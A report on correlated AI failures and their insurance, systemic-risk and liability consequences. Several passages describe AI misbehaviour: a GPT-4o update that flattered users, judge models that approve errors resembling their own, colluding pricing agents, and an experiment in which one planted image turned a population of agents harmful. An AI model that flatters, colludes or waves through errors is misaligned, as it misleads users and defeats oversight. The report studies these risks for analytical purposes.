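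An analyst who treats the 10,000 rows as independent and sees no failures would be 95% confident that the annual probability is below 0.03%, and so would confidently rule out the correct answer. With only ten independent draws, zero failures justifies 95% confidence only that the probability is below 26%. Waiting for better data isn't practical, since it would take about 300 years to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault even once.

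Most real cases lie between full independence and perfect correlation. As a rough rule, *n* companies whose losses have pairwise correlation *ρ* provide as much information about the average loss as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent companies. With a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 companies provide about as much information as ten independent ones, and a decade of their records provides about as much as 100 independent observations.

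An estimate based on past losses tends to miss more of the expected loss when shared faults account for more of it. In the group with one model and a rare fault, the fault accounts for only $1 million of the $10 million expected loss. A typical record would put the expected loss at about $9 million, which is close enough for most budgets, but nothing in the record would show that a $1 billion year is possible.

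Providers replace their models often, so ten years might contain dozens of releases, each arguably another draw. But each draw comes from a different model, and a clean record for one release is weak evidence about the next. The problem is also limited to faults that strike everyone together. If a flaw shows up at different times for different users, 1,000 companies will find it much sooner than one would.

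### How many companies share a model

Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that three providers account for over 80% of deployments of general-purpose AI models. If the three divided that 80% equally, each would serve about 267 of the 1,000 companies in the example. Suppose each provider has its own 1% annual chance of a fault that hits all its customers, and the other 200 companies fail independently. The 1-in-200-year loss is then about $270 million, roughly a quarter of the loss with a single shared model and 14 times the loss with independent failures.

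That calculation could be too pessimistic, because a provider sells several models and keeps older versions running, so a fault in one release may reach only some of its customers. It could also be too optimistic, because competing providers may rent computers from the same cloud company. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) singles out this concentration as the one truly new problem that AI poses for insurers. According to Central Banking's *ECB warns against AI market concentration in financial services*, European Central Bank researchers worry that relying too much on a few AI suppliers may make the financial system's operations more fragile.

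Buying from a different provider may not be enough to stop a company's AI systems from failing at the same time as others', according to *The AI resilience challenge*, a report published by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen in November 2026. The report distinguishes concentration from correlation, as Cueto (2026) describes in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*. Concentration means that many organisations rely on the same provider, model or infrastructure, so one disruption reaches them all. Correlation means that systems with no common supplier still fail in similar ways because they have similar training data, architecture or decision logic.

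A company that counts only its direct suppliers can miss a dependency they share. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) points out that two AI products from different vendors may be built on the same underlying model or run in the same cloud. It is harder to spot when two systems are making the same bad decisions, since both can be working normally.

The University of St. Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026) raises the possibility of failures that spread through entire industries. Its evidence is modest. It comes from 50 interviews, 36 of them with the insurer Zurich's own executives, so it mainly shows how a large insurer sees the problem. Business Quarter notes that the study did not measure how often such failures happen or what they cost.

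### Three failures with a shared cause

The clearest recent example of a shared fault comes from security software rather than AI. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices (a figure Cueto also gives) and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks on several continents. These organisations had little in common except the supplier. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

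Average losses from CrowdStrike's earlier years would not have indicated this. Its customers had received many updates without trouble, but those updates all came from the same release process, so the customers' clean records were not independent evidence.

In November 2025 an outage at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, showed how competitors can depend on the same supplier. A database change produced an oversized configuration file, which crashed software that handles customers' traffic. The rival chatbots ChatGPT and Claude both became unreachable for many users, so a person who kept one as a backup for the other might have lost both. A frequently quoted range for the damage, $5 billion to $15 billion, is a rough guess, because many customers who can't buy something during an outage will buy it later, and estimates of this kind differ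 in how they treat delayed sales.

The third case did involve a model, and nothing stopped working. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. ChatGPT had roughly 500 million weekly users at the time, so a single change in training altered the advice that a very large number of people received in the same few days. The harm is hard to estimate in dollars, and most of it fell on individuals rather than companies. Businesses whose products used a fixed earlier version of the model would not normally have received the change.

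The first two cases show that a single error at a supplier can cost billions of dollars, and the third shows that a model's behaviour can change for all its users overnight. One faulty model could plausibly cause large losses at many companies at once, but none of these cases is an example of that.

### When different models make the same mistakes

Much of the theory on shared algorithms comes from *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare*, a 2021 paper by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan. The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's crop if every field contains the same variety. The paper showed that a monoculture of algorithms can do harm even without a shock like this.

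Kleinberg and Raghavan's main example is hiring, where two companies rank the same applicants and take turns hiring the highest-ranked one still available. If both use the same algorithm, their rankings contain the same mistakes. If they rank applicants separately, one company may still hire someone the other underrates. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that the companies can end up with worse employees overall when they share an algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the separate judgements it replaced. Adopting the algorithm may still be the better choice for each company, whatever the other does.

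Buying different models restores those second chances only if the models differ enough. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this similarity in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public collections of multiple-choice answers. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

In the first collection, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In the second, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options, and the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Having the same developer raised agreement by about two percentage points in the first collection and seven in the second, so most of the agreement had other causes.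 More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for shared developers.

In the same study, Kim and colleagues simulated hiring to separate the effect of companies sharing one model from the effect of companies using different but similar models. They had 20 language models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. In the simulated market, every company advertised the same job and interviewed the top quarter of applicants, and the researchers counted how many applicants got no interview anywhere.

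| How 20 companies rank applicants | Applicants with no interview |
|---|---|
| Each at random | 0.3% |
| Each with a randomly chosen language model | About 20% |
| All with the same language model | 75% |

The first and last figures follow from the set-up, because 0.75 multiplied by itself 20 times is 0.3%, and companies with identical rankings all reject the same three-quarters of applicants. Using different models removed most of the overlap in rejections, but far more remained than if the companies had chosen independently. Some of the remaining overlap was legitimate, since every company should reject an applicant who doesn't fit the job.

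Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied 130 models on two sets of difficult questions, MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench Hard. Accurate models agree often simply because they are right, so the measure has to subtract that agreement:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means that two models show only chance agreement, the amount expected from independent models with the same accuracies. Goel and colleagues sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with those in the same band from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both sets of questions.

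They also had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even among models of equal accuracy. This is a problem for companies that use a second model to check the first, because a checker that makes similar mistakes will approve errors it was meant to catch.

Some of this agreement has innocent explanations. One wrong option may be more tempting than the others, and if the official answer is wrong, good models will be marked as sharing an error when they are right. Later studies have tried to remove such effects. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared how far models' responses deviated on 62 tasks. In one group of frontier models, the deviations had an average correlation of 0.90, which fell only to 0.84 after adjusting for task difficulty. *Inferred Generative-Process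 Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline than random guessing. It compares how often each pair of models gives the same wrong answer with how often the remaining models' wrong answers coincide on the same question, so a popular wrong option no longer counts as evidence that two models are alike.

Correlations between pairs of models also understate how often all of them fail together. Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including leading models of mid-2026. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, but a standard statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair predicted 2.3%. In the example with ten models and one model, too, equal average correlations went with very different chances of total failure. Chen proves that for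 three or more models, pairwise correlations cannot determine how often all of them are wrong.

The 5.2% is based on only 17 problems, so a few errors in the answer key would change the result noticeably. Chen's 95% interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. The inclusion of some small, weak models makes the result more striking, since each extra model adds another chance of a correct answer.

These numbers measure how models' errors coincide on the same question, while the *ρ* in the variance formula is the correlation between companies' losses in the same year. Two companies with similar models will lose money together only if both encounter, at the same time, the kind of input that the models handle badly, which often won't happen. A mistake on a mathematics problem is also very different from a $1 million loss.

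Similar errors could still cause simultaneous losses if something exposes them at the same time. Suppose five lenders use five different models that all underrate the same group of applicants. Nothing happens for years, until a court rules against one lender and applicants sue the other four. Cueto reports that Zurich and St. Gallen warn of this sort of event, where patterns may emerge through complaints, regulatory action and litigation across organisations that seem unconnected. The measurements make such a case more credible, but nobody has yet used them to estimate how large the losses would be.

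### Backup providers and several model families

The shared-fault example is deliberately extreme. It assumes that every company fails, none has an alternative, and nobody repairs the model in time to reduce the loss. Real companies can do better in all three respects.

A backup provider can greatly reduce the loss. If 800 of the 1,000 companies could switch quickly enough to avoid any loss, the shared fault would cost $200 million instead of $1 billion, and the expected loss would fall from $10 million to $2 million. Few companies seem ready to switch that quickly. *Zapier survey warns of AI vendor lock-in in enterprises* (eCommerceNews, 2026) reports that 89% of 542 US executives surveyed believed they could change AI vendors within a month, but only 6% said they could stop using their main vendor without disruption. Zapier, which sponsored the survey, sells software that connects other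 companies' products, so it benefits from worries about lock-in. But even a switch within a month would be too slow to help in an outage that lasts an afternoon. Zurich advises testing the switch in advance, along with the ability to override the AI's decisions.

Switching to a backup also requires someone to notice the failure. An outage is obvious within minutes, but a model may start giving slightly worse medical summaries and continue for months before anyone notices. Even then, switching will not help much if the backup has similar weaknesses.

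Using several model families at once also has mixed results. It protects well against a bad update, since each developer releases its own updates. In the example, replacing one shared model with ten unconnected ones cuts the loss per fault from $1 billion to $100 million. Using several families protects less well against blind spots that the models share. In a pool of 15 models that Josef Chen tested on a mixture of subjects, errors had an average correlation of 0.528 within a family and 0.459 between families. On a harder set of questions, the figures were 0.402 and 0.380. A buyer who wants models that fail differently would do better to measure their errors than to rely on choosing different vendors.

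### Fast patches and the case for sharing

One advantage of a shared model is that its provider can fix it for everyone at once. OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update for hundreds of millions of people within days, and none of them had to install anything. If 1,000 companies had each trained a model with the same flaw, some would still be using their flawed models years later.

A fast repair helps less if the damage is already done. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, but technicians then had to restart many of the affected machines by hand, which took days. Similarly, fixing an AI model does not by itself recover payments an agent has already sent or records it has deleted. Repairs can also introduce shared faults, because they reach everyone through the same channel. The faulty CrowdStrike update, for example, was meant to help the software detect new attacks.

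A provider can reduce that danger by releasing updates in stages. If an update goes first to ten of the 1,000 companies, and the provider notices the fault before the rest receive it, the loss is $10 million instead of $1 billion. This only works for faults that the provider is looking for. By OpenAI's account, the small share of users who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o before its full release liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy, and it
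 went ahead.

The best argument for a shared model is that it may fail less. A large provider can pay for more testing than 1,000 separate companies can, and its customers find flaws for one another. Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation offers some support, because better models made up for some loss of variety. Companies hired the best applicants when each used the newest model from one of five developers, even though those models made more similar errors than a random selection of models did. But variety still helped, since the worst of the language-model options was for every company to use the same randomly chosen model.

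Suppose better testing lowers each company's annual chance of failure from 1% to 0.2%, but all the remaining failures come from a shared fault. The group's expected loss falls from $10 million to $2 million. But once in 500 years, on average, the group loses $1 billion, whereas with independent failures it would practically never lose more than $30 million. The 1-in-200-year loss is zero, because the group has a loss in fewer than one year in 200.

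A company that considers only itself should choose the shared model, and so should a government that can absorb a $1 billion loss and wants the fewest failures over time. An insurer that covers all 1,000 companies with $100 million in reserves could pay only a tenth of the claims in a year when the shared model failed. It might reasonably prefer the separate models despite their higher expected loss, or charge more to cover the shared one.

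## How simultaneous failures can cost more than the sum of separate ones

The examples so far use a fixed cost of $1 million per failure, but real failures often cost more each when many happen at once. Correlation then raises the expected loss itself, so adding up estimates made for each company in isolation gives a total that is too low.

### A cost that grows with the number of failures

Suppose that when *k* of the 1,000 companies fail together, each of them loses

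$1 million × (1 + *k* ÷ 100)

In a group of 1,000 companies, one that fails alone loses $1.01 million. If 100 fail together, each loses $2 million, and if all 1,000 do, each loses $11 million. When *k* companies fail together, their total loss in millions of dollars is *k* + *k*² ÷ 100.

Each company still has a 1% annual chance of failure. If failures are independent, about ten companies fail in a typical year and the expected total is about $11 million. If all failures come from one shared fault, there is a 1% chance of losing $11 billion, so the expected total is $110 million.

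The difference comes from the *k*² term. The average of *k*² equals the square of the average *k* plus the variance of *k*, so anything that increases the variance also increases the expected loss.

| Average correlation between companies | Expected loss at a fixed $1 million per failure | Expected loss with growing cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | $11 million |
| 0.01 | $10 million | $12 million |
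| 0.1 | $10 million | $21 million |
| 1 | $10 million | $110 million |

A company that had only ever failed alone would estimate its expected loss at about $10,000 a year, but the true figure, including the risk of a shared fault, is $110,000.

Part of this cost falls on other companies. If one company leaves the shared model for an unrelated one that fails just as often, its expected loss drops by about $99,000 a year. The other 999 save about $100,000 a year in total, because one fewer company competes for help when the shared model fails. If switching cost $150,000 a year, the company would keep the shared model, even though the group would gain if it switched.

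The growth rate in this example is invented, but several mechanisms could produce something like it:

- **No spare suppliers.** One company can move to another provider in an emergency. A thousand may find that the other providers have no room.
- **Overloaded repair crews.** If technicians can restore 50 companies a day, a company that fails alone waits one day. When 1,000 fail together, the last waits 20 days and the average wait is ten and a half.
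- **Forced sales.** Firms that need cash at the same moment sell the same assets, which pushes prices down and causes losses for others who hold them.
- **Loss of confidence.** Customers may abandon a whole type of product after a widely reported failure, including versions that work. Insurers can react in the same way. Trout and colleagues, whose report on insuring AI agents supplied the incident index, warn that a sudden withdrawal of cover could greatly enlarge the economic damage from an AI catastrophe, as happened with terrorism insurance after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

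Some costs shrink when failures coincide. If only one shop's website goes down, the shop loses customers to its rivals, but if every shop's website is down, many customers will wait and buy later. How much the overlap raises or lowers the total cost depends on the kind of failure, so an analyst has to estimate it case by case.

### CoVaR

Bank regulators have worked on this problem since the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, when losses spread from a few institutions to many others. Banks usually measure their own risk by value at risk, the loss that they exceed with only a small stated probability. (The 1-in-200-year loss is one example.) Adrian and Brunnermeier, in *CoVaR*, a paper first circulated in 2008, extend this to the whole financial system:

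ΔCoVaR of bank *i* = VaR(system, when *i* is in distress) − VaR(system, when *i* is in its median state)

"Distress" means the bank's loss equals its own value at risk. The formula measures how much the system's value at risk rises when one bank goes from an ordinary week to a very bad one.

Adrian and Brunnermeier estimate ΔCoVaR from share prices. For each institution, they fit a line that predicts the cutoff for the system's worst 1% of weekly losses from that institution's loss. They then multiply the line's slope by the difference between the institution's losses in a bad week and a median week. If the slope is 0.3 and a bank loses 12% in a bad week and nothing in a median one, its ΔCoVaR is 3.6 percentage points.

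A similar calculation can be applied to the 1,000-company example. If failures are independent, the group's 1-in-200-year loss is only about $1.4 million higher when a given company fails than when it doesn't. If the companies share a fault, the group's 1-in-200-year loss is $11 billion when that company fails and zero when it doesn't.

Each company in the shared-fault group has a very large ΔCoVaR, even though none of them causes another to fail. Adrian and Brunnermeier intend this result, because they describe small institutions with the same exposures as "systemic as a herd" and want the measure to flag each member. However, ΔCoVaR cannot distinguish a bank that spreads trouble from one that only suffers alongside the rest, and they advise regulators not to base taxes on it.

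### Marginal and systemic expected shortfall

Acharya, Pedersen and colleagues (2010), in *Measuring Systemic Risk*, reverse the condition and ask how one bank fares when the whole system is in trouble. They use two measures:

marginal expected shortfall = the bank's average loss on the market's worst 5% of days

systemic expected shortfall = the average of (*za* − *w*), given that *W* < *zA*

Here *a* is the bank's assets, *w* is its capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses), and *A* and *W* are the totals for all banks. The fraction *z*, roughly 8% to 12%, is the capital that banks need for each dollar of assets. Systemic expected shortfall is the average amount by which a bank falls short of its required capital during a crisis in which the banks as a group fall short. If a bank with $100 billion in assets needs $8 billion in capital and would have $5 billion left in such a crisis,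 its systemic expected shortfall is $3 billion. Adding these amounts across all banks gives the shortage for the whole system.

Acharya and colleagues' model assumes that the rest of the economy bears no cost while total capital is above the threshold, and that the cost rises with every dollar of shortfall below it. They illustrate this by comparing Barings with Lehman Brothers. When Barings, a British bank, failed in 1995, the Dutch bank ING bought it and took on its debts, with little disruption. Lehman failed in 2008, when the whole system was short of capital, and the damage was far greater.

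When losses start only past a threshold, two groups with the same average correlation can cause very different expected losses. The previous section compared a group that used ten separate models with a group that used one model with a rare fault. Both had an average correlation of 0.099, and under the growing cost described above, both would have an expected loss of about $21 million. But suppose outsiders lose $10 million for each failure beyond the 200th in a year. Their expected loss is then about $0.1 million a year from the group with ten models and $8 million from the group with one.

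The optimal charge on a bank in this model has two main parts. The first is the expected loss on its government-guaranteed debts if it fails. The second accounts for harm to the economy that the bank would otherwise ignore. It is the product of the probability of a crisis, the bank's systemic expected shortfall and the harm that each missing dollar does to the economy, with an adjustment for the cost of capital.

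Some evidence suggests that the extra term measures something real. When US regulators tested the largest banks in early 2009, the banks' capital shortages had a correlation of about 0.6 with their marginal expected shortfall. Measures of each bank's risk in isolation, including its average loss in its own worst outcomes, did little to explain which banks suffered in the crisis. Acharya and colleagues also rank Bear Stearns, the first major US firm to effectively fail, as the most systemically risky on data from June 2007. This ranking is weaker evidence because they used losses from the crisis itself to decide how much weight to give each factor.

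### Why AI deployers lack the data

Adrian and Brunnermeier used share prices from 1971 to 2013 for 1,823 institutions, each with at least 260 weeks of prices. AI deployers have no comparable daily record of losses from AI. Publicly traded deployers have share prices, but these also respond to interest rates, sales and everything else that affects the company.

Systemic expected shortfall also needs a threshold. For banks, this is the amount of capital they are required to hold. The nearest equivalent of capital for AI deployers might be spare staff and backup systems, but companies don't report these in any common unit, and nobody knows how many companies could fail before the rest of the economy suffered.

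Crises are rare, so Acharya and colleagues have to infer a bank's losses in a crisis from its losses on moderately bad days. They multiply those smaller losses by a factor that depends on the tail exponent. If a crisis day is 100 times rarer than a moderately bad one, the factor is 4.6 with an exponent of 3 and about 66 with an exponent of 1.1. A shared fault in an AI model may produce no smaller losses to multiply, because every company's system may work until the day they all fail.

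### The Change Healthcare attack

A cyberattack on Change Healthcare, an American subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, shows how a failure at one company can affect people who have never heard of it. Change Healthcare is a clearinghouse that passes information and payments between hospitals, pharmacies and health insurers. It handled 15 billion transactions a year and one in three patient records.

On February 21, 2024, the ransomware group ALPHV BlackCat encrypted large parts of Change's systems. According to the American Hospital Association, every hospital in the country was affected, directly or indirectly. Hospitals could still treat patients, but many could not confirm a patient's insurance or submit claims through Change, so insurers' payments stopped arriving.

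The lack of cash spread quickly. The American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals in March, and its *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Having Significant Disruptions on Patient Care, Hospitals' Finances* (2024) reports that about 82% of them saw an effect on cash flow. Nearly 60% of those put the effect at $1 million a day or more. Hospitals with larger reserves or a second clearinghouse did better.

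The disruption then affected patients, who had no contract with Change and no say in its security. Some struggled to fill prescriptions. Nearly 40% of hospitals said patients had difficulty getting care because insurers' approvals were late, and 74% reported some direct effect on care. Taxpayers also became involved, as the government had issued $2.5 billion in advance Medicare and Medicaid payments by March 20 to keep hospitals and doctors running, according to SANS's *AHA Survey* (2024).

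Hospitals had alternatives, but these did not work well at this scale. In the survey, 67% of hospitals said switching clearinghouses was difficult or very difficult. Workarounds were only somewhat successful for 81% and unsuccessful for another 11%. The American Hospital Association (2024) told the US Senate that Change had not fully restored many of its services two months after the attack.

The survey probably overstates the lasting damage. The association represents hospitals and was asking for help on their behalf, and badly affected hospitals had more reason to respond. Insurers also eventually paid many of the delayed claims. But a hospital can run out of money while it waits, and later payment does not undo the effects of a patient going two weeks without medicine.

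An expected-loss estimate for Change alone would have covered its repairs, lost business and legal costs. Each hospital's estimate might have included a short clearinghouse outage and the cost of switching to another clearinghouse in normal times. The sum of these estimates would still have left out the harm to patients and the extra cost of thousands of providers looking for a substitute at once.

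### AI agents that affect one another

AI agents can pass on failures much faster than hospitals do, because they increasingly exchange messages and make transactions without waiting for a person. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide the resulting failures into three kinds:

- **Miscoordination:** agents with compatible goals get in one another's way. For example, the purchasing agents of 50 hospitals might all respond to a rumoured shortage by ordering extra stock, and so create a real one.
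- **Conflict:** agents with opposing goals harm one another or third parties, as when two bidding agents keep raising their offers for the same scarce supply.
- **Collusion:** agents cooperate when they shouldn't, for instance by keeping prices high.

They also list factors that make such failures more likely, including network effects and unstable feedback between agents.

Collusion provides the best real example of harm that tests of a single system would miss. One of Hammond and colleagues' case studies is the German petrol market, where many stations adopted pricing software from about 2017. The economist Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that in markets with two or three stations, profit margins rose only if all the stations adopted the software. The harm from one station's software, measured alone, was therefore about zero, and adding up these separate measurements would have left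 out the harm that occurred when every station used it. This software was much simpler than today's AI agents.

Simple arithmetic shows why cascades are hard to price. If each faulty agent causes an average of *R* others to fail, one initial fault leads to

1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *R*)

failures, as long as *R* is below 1. That is two failures if *R* is 0.5, ten if it is 0.9 and 20 if it is 0.95. At 1 or above, the failures keep spreading until they run out of agents or someone stops them. Adrian and Brunnermeier use the same kind of series to describe losses that pass back and forth between two groups of banks. Testing an agent by itself reveals how often the initial fault occurs but not the value of *R*, and near 1 a small error in *R* greatly changes the expected loss.

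In 2024 Xiangming Gu and colleagues simulated a cascade by planting one doctored image in the memory of a single agent. The image spread through conversations between pairs of agents until nearly all of them behaved harmfully, in simulated populations of up to a million. However, all the agents ran the same model, and the researchers measured harmful behaviour rather than financial losses. *Colosseum* (2026) audits groups of cooperating agents for collusion. Estimating *R* for agents in commercial use would require logs of which agents interacted with each other, and companies rarely share those.

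Trading algorithms have interacted at high speed for years, and their record is somewhat reassuring. They have caused "flash crashes", in which prices collapse within minutes, but these have so far done limited damage, according to Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*. Prices quickly recovered and only a few institutions suffered. Exchanges also have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too far. Companies could similarly cap how much AI agents may spend or delete without a person's approval, which would lower *R*.

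### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

Cecchetti and colleagues wrote for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that watches for threats to the financial system as a whole. They trace financial systemic risk to five sources:

- institutions that owe money at short notice but hold assets they can't sell quickly
- exposure of many institutions to the same risk
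- connections between institutions
- services with few substitutes
- heavy borrowing

Cecchetti and colleagues then match these with features of AI. The use of similar models and the concentration of providers each contribute to four of the five, and the difficulty of monitoring AI contributes to all five. They present these as possible links and don't estimate how strong each one is. They add that the risks come from how companies and societies choose to deploy AI, and are not inherent in the technology.

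The ESRB has since issued a formal warning about the most advanced AI models, announced on July 7 in the press release *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). In June it had raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe". It expects these models to strengthen defences eventually but to favour attackers in the short to medium term, as PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026) reports. Attackers could use the models against a bank that doesn't use AI at all, so a list of risks from the bank's own AI systems would not include such an attack.

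In finance, a risk is systemic if it could stop the system from working. *A Survey of Systemic Risk Analytics* (2018) quotes a 2010 European Central Bank definition that requires instability widespread enough to materially damage growth and welfare. The EU's AI Act instead uses the term for risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities at least equal to those of the most advanced ones. Such a risk must also have a significant effect on the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, rights or society, and its effects must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain".

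The Act's definition thus starts from the kind of model, and the financial one from what happens to the system. These invented cases show how far they can diverge:

| Case | Systemic in the financial sense? | Systemic under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| An old, simple fraud filter that most banks share blocks all card payments for a week | Probably | No, since the model isn't general-purpose |
| A leading chatbot gives millions of people slightly worse health advice | Probably not | Possibly |
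| Criminals use a leading model to shut down a payment system | Probably | Probably |

*Recital 110* in the Act's preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists examples that confirm the broader reach. They include major accidents and disruption of critical sectors, but also the spread of false or discriminatory content, which can do great harm while every system keeps running. A company may therefore overlook a shared but unsophisticated tool if it follows the Act's definition, or widespread harm that disrupts no system if it follows the financial definition.

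### How far the comparison with banks holds

Banks lend to one another, so one bank's failure can directly wipe out another's assets. AI deployers mostly don't lend to one another, so if a retailer's AI system fails, no other retailer has to write off a loan. Most deployers also can't suffer a run, in which depositors all demand their money at once, and few would have to sell assets within hours to survive.

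Debts between institutions may matter less than this suggests, however. Adrian and Brunnermeier consider indirect effects, such as falling prices after forced sales, more important than losses through direct contracts. Members of a group can also fail together without being linked, as the shared-fault example shows. Dependence on a service can spread losses much as a debt does. Hospitals needed Change Healthcare to process claims, and its failure left them short of cash, as a borrower's default would have.

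The comparison is closest for financial firms that use AI. They have debts, depositors and assets they may have to sell quickly, and similar models could lead them to sell at the same time. A European Central Bank study of November 2026 found that a shared provider can expose institutions to the same risks even if they use AI for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

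Unlike a bank without capital, other companies can switch off the AI and do the work by hand. This works best early on, while the people who used to do the work are still there. If ten employees remain from a department of 100, they can cover perhaps a tenth of the work. Cecchetti and colleagues warn that reliance on AI can also erode people's skills. The fallback is therefore likely to weaken as deployment succeeds, and a company that tested it two years ago may no longer have it.

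Public authorities may also find it harder to help when a widely used AI model fails than when institutions run short of cash. In a panic, a central bank can create money and lend it to sound banks within a day. The US government could ease the Change Healthcare crisis with advance payments because hospitals needed cash, but it has no comparable reserve of trained staff or computing capacity to lend when a widely used model fails.

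## Harm to people who are not on the deployer's balance sheet

The harm to patients after the attack on Change Healthcare is what economists call external harm, which falls on people other than those who decide on an activity and profit from it. The law professor Gabriel Weil gives a simple AI example in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). OpenAI makes a product, someone buys and uses it, and a third person gets hurt. The product's price doesn't reflect that risk because the third person took no part in the sale.

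Harm to customers is more likely to cost a company money than harm to outsiders. The economist Steven Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, points out that customers who know about a danger take it into account when they buy, so a safer product can sell for more. Outsiders don't buy the product, so they depend mainly on tort law, which lets people sue for injuries other than broken contracts. If courts made every company compensate every victim in full, a company's own expected loss would include all the harm it caused, but in practice companies never pay for much of that harm.

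### A company can't lose more than it has

Limited liability means that a company's owners can lose what they invested, but victims generally can't claim the owners' other property. The company's loss is therefore the smaller of the harm it causes and the assets it holds.

Suppose a company with $50 million in assets deploys an AI system that has a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of causing $5 billion of harm to outsiders.

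expected harm = 0.001 × $5 billion = $5 million a year

company's expected loss = 0.001 × $50 million = $50,000 a year

The company counts only 1% of the harm, even though its probability estimate is correct and the calculation assumes that every victim sues and wins.

Once the harm exceeds $50 million, the company also has no financial reason to limit it. An emergency plan that limited the damage to $500 million would prevent $4.5 million a year in expected harm but would not save the company any money.

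The cap matters most when losses have a heavy tail. In the earlier example with a tail exponent of 1.1, the average failure cost $11 million. A company with $50 million in assets would count about $4.2 million of that. The other $6.8 million comes entirely from the 1.4% of failures that cost more than the company owns.

Small deployers reach this limit long before large model providers do. The practical test that *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes for the leading AI developers is whether they could pay about $20 billion in damages, an amount insurers could feasibly cover in full or in large part. The company in the example would fail at 1/400 of that amount.

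### Shavell's judgment-proof problem

A party is "judgment-proof" if it can't pay everything it legally owes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this changes behaviour. In a simplified version of the model, a company chooses an amount of care *x*, which lowers the probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that would cause harm *h*. The best choice for society minimises the cost of care plus expected harm:

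*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*

A company with assets *y* instead minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × (the smaller of *y* and *h*)

Society benefits from more spending on care until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected harm, but the company stops when the last dollar saves it one dollar in expected payments. If its assets are 1% of the possible harm, it stops while another dollar of care would still prevent about $100 of expected harm.

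For example, suppose a $40,000 safeguard would halve the annual chance of the $5 billion disaster. It would prevent $2.5 million in expected harm, more than 60 times its cost. But it would save the company only $25,000, so the company wouldn't buy it.

Shavell's second effect is on whether the company deploys the system at all. If the system earns $1 million a year, the company expects to keep $950,000 after subtracting its own expected loss of $50,000. Unless customers gain a great deal beyond what they pay, society loses about $4 million a year. Shavell's example is a utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in damage.

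The company's incentives also depend on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it took less than reasonable care. If a court would treat the $40,000 safeguard as reasonable care, the company buys it under negligence because doing so removes its whole $50,000 expected loss. But it then pays for none of the remaining $2.5 million in expected harm, so it still has too much reason to deploy. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that Shavell's comparison of the two rules assumes care takes effort, not money. Money spent on safety is no longer available to victims, which changes the company's calculation.

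Companies in this position also have little reason to insure. A fair premium for full cover would be $5 million a year, and 99% of it would pay for harm the company would otherwise leave to others. Shavell proves that a company indifferent to risk would buy no cover.

The model slightly understates how much harm owners take into account if "assets" means only cash and equipment, because owners also stand to lose future profits. If investors value the company at $1 billion, its owners could lose that much in a $5 billion disaster, so they take 20% of the harm into account. Managers may also fear for their careers or not want to hurt people.

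### Harm that nobody makes the company pay for

A company rich enough to pay may still never have to.

Victims may be unable to prove who hurt them. From the 1940s to 1971, American doctors prescribed the synthetic hormone DES to pregnant women, and some of the daughters later developed a rare cancer. Many could not show which manufacturer had made the pills their mothers took decades earlier. In 1980, California's Supreme Court let these women seek damages from manufacturers according to market share, but courts in Missouri and Iowa rejected that solution. AI could raise similar problems. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) notes that it can be hard to prove whether AI played any part in a cyberattack.

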